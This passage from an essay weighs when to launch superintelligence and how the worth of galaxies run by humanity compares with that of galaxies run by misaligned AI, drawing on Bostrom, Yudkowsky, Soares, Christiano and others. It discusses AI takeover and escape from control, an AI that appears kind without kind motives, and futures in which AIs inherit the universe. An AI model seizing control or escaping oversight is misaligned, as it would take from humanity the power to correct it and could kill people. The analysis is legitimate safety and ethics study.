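*t* = (1/*g*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *ρ* + *g*) / (*m* − *n*)],

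or no delay if this is negative. An appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for a discount rate of 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
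| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers could then test the system itself. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full use. Old, sick and poor people would generally do better with an earlier launch. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would favour a longer wait.

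The paper does not recommend a policy, and Bostrom said in the online discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. One critic predicted that people would still quote the paper as a case for speed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, headed its summary with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

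Another critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom's formula does not quite imply this, since it requires at least a 3% chance of success, which no earlier generation had. But it would permit a generation with a 4% chance of success to take a 96% risk of ending humanity, which anyone who gives weight to later generations will find unacceptable.

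*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) shows how much the acceptable risk of launching superintelligence depends on one's moral view. It weighs that risk against the other disasters that could happen during a delay, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who want to survive would accept a higher risk.

Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks most arguments about timing use far too short a timescale, since humanity would lose very few galaxies even by waiting 1,000 years. The bigger drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Over 1,000 years, that chance is about 1% if the risk is 0.1% a century, about 10% if it is 1% a century, and 89% if it is 20% a century.

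Nesov answers that people cause nearly all such risks, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control them too. That is plausible for dangers such as engineered pandemics, which call for similar cooperation, but less convincing if the pause itself creates the danger. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

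Nesov suggests cryonics for people who would die during the wait. They would be frozen after death in the hope that later technology could restore them. He takes the unpopularity of cryonics as a sign that few people who want fast AI for the sake of longer lives are serious about that reason. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve enough of the brain, but he sees large social obstacles. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that a reconstructed person might be more like a twin of the person who died than the same person.

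*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* doubts that anyone can predict the distant effects of a delay well enough to justify large sacrifices now. Hardly anyone would accept a devastating war for the sake of predicted benefits in the remote future. The comparison with war fits an AI takeover less well, because a takeover could settle within decades who controls the galaxies and could be impossible to reverse. But the doubt about prediction does apply to delaying AI, because a pause helps only if people use the time to make AI safer, and that is hard to predict even a few years ahead.

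## Moral comparisons of human and AI control

Step 7 of the argument is that humanity would otherwise have used the resources for something better. The size of the loss is therefore a difference. If humanity would get an average value *h* from each galaxy and the AI would get *a*, a takeover of *N* galaxies loses

*N* × (*h* − *a*).

Counting the lives that humanity could have supported gives the size of the loss only if galaxies controlled by an AI would have no moral value. Their value might be positive or negative, and humanity might make worse use of its own galaxies than people like to think.

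### Why an AI's galaxies might be worth almost nothing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, including the standards people use to improve their morals. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and purposes he could never understand, but he thinks such a civilisation will not arise by accident.

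Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a mind lacked just one human value. A mind with almost all human values, but no dislike of repetition, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. If the missing value were conscious experience, the mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every one.

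A mind that never tried anything new would fail, but Yudkowsky argues that an efficient mind would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it, so it would not need anything like boredom. He considers the human wish for novelty for its own sake a quirk of evolution.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and fragile only while people are still defining them. An AI that pursued the whole of human value plus some unrelated quantity could, on certain assumptions, still run a good world. Another objection in the same discussion is that things can be plentiful without anyone aiming for them, as carbon dioxide is today. Christiano doubts that happiness would become plentiful this way. Even if an AI wanted, for its own reasons, objects that happened to be conscious, he would not expect a morally significant amount of good experience,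 because nobody would be trying to produce it.

### Humans, aliens and misaligned AI

Soares ranks four kinds of future from best to worst, and suspects that the value drops by a large factor at each step:

1. Humanity has a superintelligence that serves what people would want on reflection.
2. Humanity keeps control but never builds a superintelligence.
3. An alien species, picked at random, pursues what it would want on reflection.
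4. A misaligned AI pursues its own goals.

He doubts the second could last. He gives odds of about 4 to 1 that aliens or their AIs would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence.

Soares expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI because evolution would have shaped their values, as it shaped ours. He thinks humans care about outsiders because our ancestors' success depended on more than their close relatives, they could not calculate exactly which favours would benefit them, and natural selection had no time to narrow their concern again. Some aliens may have a similar history. An AI would more likely be trained by rewarding success at tasks, and Soares expects the resulting goals to have much less in common with human values.

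Soares's argument about consciousness starts from an imaginary time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. From outside, the machine would seem to plan factories, probes and defences brilliantly, although it had no thoughts or feelings. If control over the future doesn't require consciousness, people may be conscious only because of how their brains happened to evolve. Assuming his picture is broadly right, Soares puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at between a quarter and a third. He is more pessimistic about AI, and is about 90% confident that if somebody made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

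Soares calls his numbers off the cuff and does not set out the theory of consciousness behind them, so they are hard for others to check. His comparison with aliens also fits some AIs better than others. Today's language models first learn to imitate human writing, and the values they state are close to the ones people approve of. That could give an AI more in common with people than an alien would, unless it learned to write like a kind person without acquiring a kind person's motives.

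Sharing values with people could even make a civilisation worse. A conscious species that understands suffering might enjoy causing it, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no interest in suffering. Soares thinks such cruelty would be rare among aliens. But an indifferent AI could cause suffering without wanting to. Pain may have evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, and an AI might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. It would have no motive to spare them, and *a* could then be negative, so an empty universe would be better.

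### Whether an AI civilisation could be a good one

In 2018 Christiano asked which AIs people should be content to let inherit the galaxies, even if those AIs did not share human aims. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must achieve at least 90% of what humanity would achieve with an aligned AI. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by building them, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

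Christiano warned against settling the question by sympathy. An AI might have experiences that matter morally and still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. He thought comparing AIs to companies was as accurate as comparing them, as many people do, to children who will grow up to be strange but admirable. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit. Developers might also train such an AI to seem lovable, and anyone who doubted it would look heartless.

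He did think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and described a deliberately far-fetched way to get one. People simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own appears. If tests show that it is kind enough to make the same offer to others, they give it control of the real world. If all kind civilisations did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and each would avoid a 10% risk of extinction. Nobody would have designed the newcomers to share human aims, yet it is hard to see why they would use the galaxies much worse than people would. A commenter objected that people would hand over control only because the tests had shown that the newcomers' values were close enough to their own, which is what alignment was supposed to achieve.

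In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett suggests that people think poorly of AI-run futures largely because they picture a paperclip maximiser. He finds reasons both for and against thinking that unaligned AIs would be less conscious than aligned ones. He concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain, and may be about zero, for someone who simply adds up welfare across all minds, but that the work is much more clearly good for anyone who gives special weight to the human species or to people now alive.

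One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* conceded that there is no clear and strong case that unaligned AIs are less valuable, but did not expect most future beings to come from economic production. That is a serious problem for any defence of AI-run futures that relies on an economy of conscious workers. If most minds exist instead because somebody wanted them to, the value of the future depends mainly on what those in charge want. The commenter expected people who reflected at length to become more altruistic.

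Step 3 is only the claim that the AI would be indifferent to people, which does not settle any of this. An AI could care nothing for humans and still fill its galaxies with minds that enjoy their lives. It could also care about people and have a mixture of other aims. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends teaching AIs good values partly as insurance in case people lose control of them. Such an AI might take over without violence, leave people a flourishing Earth, and do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

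| Who or what runs the galaxies | Indifferent to people? | Possible value of its galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| A paperclip maximiser | Yes | About zero |
| An AI whose workers suffer | Yes | Below zero |
| Conscious AIs with projects they enjoy | Quite possibly | Anything from slight to very high |
| A simulated civilisation that passed a test of kindness | No | Perhaps close to that of a human future |
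| An AI that learned some human values but escaped control | No | Depends on which values it learned |

Barnett's case therefore challenges step 7, and could succeed even if steps 1 to 6 were true. A kind civilisation like the one Christiano describes would make step 3 false, so that possibility is no comfort to someone who already expects an indifferent AI.

### What humanity would make of the galaxies

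If a small difference in values can ruin a future, people also have reason to worry about one another, since no two people have exactly the same values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it is far from obvious that AIs should follow human preferences at all, and note that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

Ordinary decent people might also waste most of the resources they controlled. *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, rates futures on a scale where extinction with no worthwhile successor is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1. A future rates 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of that best future and a 70% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how many of the futures in which humanity survives would rate above 0.5 if nobody made a serious effort to aim for the best.

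Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy, free people, no war and very little suffering. Even this society could have a flaw that its inhabitants never noticed. They might own digital minds and treat them as software. They might fill other planets with blissful machines when what matters is friendship and achievement, or the other way round. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

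MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02, because one very low score drags down everything else. If each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the expected product is

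(1/2)^5 ≈ 0.03.

This result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a civilisation wise enough to get one right might well get the others right too. If all five scores were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent scores. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises two other objections. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, although people could easily create a future worse than nothing. And with hundreds of factors, the expected value would be so tiny that almost any effort to improve the future would seem more important than survival.

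Forethought argues that most views on which extra galaxies add little value are still hard to satisfy, but for a different reason. Suppose a utopia around one star achieves half of all possible good, and bad things count separately on a similar scale. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could then lose half the possible value by creating one star system's worth of misery. Adding good and bad together before applying the limit on value avoids this, but has an odd result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled the happiness elsewhere, adding a utopia around one star would lift the future from as bad as extinction to more than halfway to the best possible.

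None of this shows that humanity will do badly. People are more likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it, and they might come to agree on what is good or trade with those who disagree. Even a small fraction of the best possible value could be a great deal. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that today's world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, yet nobody would call it barren.

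### Who would own them

Human control might also mean control by a small number of very rich people. This debate became more concrete in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue describes how people might divide up space. Everyone receives a claim they can sell, slavery and torture are illegal everywhere, and a tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

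Because people can trade their claims to galaxies for property on Earth, those who are rich when superintelligence arrives could end up owning most of the galaxies for good. The epilogue accepts a permanent underclass that is wealthy by present standards. One critic replied that rich and poor would differ in how long they live, since a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and could keep their owner alive about a thousand times as long. The critic compared the plan to Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, which let a few buyers take control. People who expect wealth to become permanent could also be encouraged to grab as much as they can now and to oppose safety measures that delay their gains.

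The comparison with Russia is imperfect because everyone in the scenario receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would have to sell. A commenter on *AI 2040* also doubted that Earth would have enough money to buy out more than a small minority. But some people would sell anyway, and the critic suggested banning sales or handing out space 1,000 light years at a time. At that rate, it would take 16.5 million rounds to reach the edge of the affectable universe.

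Equal shares would not guarantee good use either. The same commenter worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that mutual tolerance has worked better than most alternatives, and that few settlers would hold the same dogma for thousands of years. Another participant answered that some believers would tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread as others copied it and competed to show their devotion.

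Others think the dispute is naive. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), blames a lack of imagination for the belief that people will be able to trade AI shares for galaxies after a superintelligence arrives. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone would respect private property on that scale when it is not secure even on Earth, and argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it. If these critics are right, the division of space matters only in futures where people keep control of AI.

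Concentrated ownership makes *h* more of a gamble. Suppose one person in ten would use galaxies well. If everyone had an equal share, about a tenth of the galaxies would be used well. A single owner picked at random would have a one in ten chance of using them all well, and would otherwise waste them. The average share used well is the same in both cases, but a real winner would not be picked at random. Forethought warns that if whoever arrives first may keep what they find, the galaxies will go to those most willing to grab them.

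### How the loss changes with the two values

In this comparison, a galaxy put to the best feasible use counts as 1, and the number of reachable galaxies is Ord's figure of 20 billion. The values below are illustrative. The 0.03 comes from the model with five independent factors, and the second row uses Christiano's guess of 25%.

| Case | *h* | *a* | Loss, in ideally used galaxies | Share of humanity's value lost |
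|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do well, AI makes paperclips | 0.8 | 0 | 16 billion | 100% |
| People do well, AI recovers a quarter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12 billion | 75% |
| People do badly, AI makes paperclips | 0.03 | 0 | 600 million | 100% |
| Both do badly, AI slightly worse | 0.03 | 0.02 | 200 million | 33% |
| Both do equally badly | 0.03 | 0.03 | None | None |
| AI does better | 0.03 | 0.05 | A gain of 400 million | None |
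| AI causes great suffering | 0.03 | −0.03 | 1.2 billion | 200% |

In the third row, humanity loses everything it would have achieved, but that was only 3% of what the galaxies could have held. Doubling *h* would be worth as much as preventing an otherwise certain takeover.

Even if *h* is low, the proportional loss from AI control could still be large, because an AI would also have to do well on every factor at once. Suppose value is the product of five factors, and people would score 0.7 on each while an AI would score 0.5. People would then achieve 0.7^5, or about 0.17, and the AI 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A modest disadvantage on each factor would eliminate more than 80% of the value people would have achieved.

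The subtraction also leaves out what people could learn. Suppose *h* is 0.3, and *a* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, so that both average 0.3 and the expected loss seems to be zero. If people stayed in control until they knew which it was, they could hand over the galaxies in the good case and keep them in the bad one, for an average of

½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45.

An immediate takeover would then lose a third of the value. This is Christiano's main reason for preferring an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. The argument assumes that people would find out the truth and act on it, but their record with other animals gives some reason to doubt this.

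Even where the table shows no loss, a takeover could kill everyone alive. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed and replaced will object to such a takeover, whatever the galaxies are worth.

### Whether the galaxies are humanity's to claim

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) questions whether humanity should expect to decide how to use everything it can reach. By the "cosmic host" he means the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

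The host might have norms, much as countries have laws of war, and might care what happens in places it does not control. Bostrom gives both prudent and moral reasons to respect such norms. It could be prudent because humanity could meet members of the host later, or already be living in one of their simulations. He compares the moral case to sharing a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open. A passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. Bostrom also sees no reason to think that our species is better at discovering moral truths than far more capable beings are.

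He concludes that people should design a superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen". It might be free to use some of the resources within its reach for its own purposes, but it would not decide how much. Votes might be allocated by civilisation, by available energy or by age, and humanity should not insist on the rule it finds fairest.

But nobody knows what the norms are, and they might let each civilisation keep everything it reaches first. Bostrom also allows that misaligned AIs from many civilisations might all have similar goals, in which case the host could consist largely of AIs that replaced their makers. Obeying that host's norms might be prudent, but it is less clear why it would be right.

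Soares wants people to treat aliens fairly and kindly, including aliens who would not return the favour, but he regards this as a human value with no higher authority behind it. If humanity could reach three times as many resources as its neighbours, he probably would not give away a third of its stars to make the shares equal, because he expects people to do more good with them. Bostrom, by contrast, takes seriously the possibility that cosmic norms are part of what morality is. If they are, humanity's own estimate of *h* would not settle who should have the stars.

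An indifferent AI would respect such norms only when doing so served its goals. If these norms entitled humanity to 1% of the 20 billion galaxies, a takeover could deprive humanity of at most 200 million. The AI might also seize the other 19.8 billion, to which humanity had no claim.
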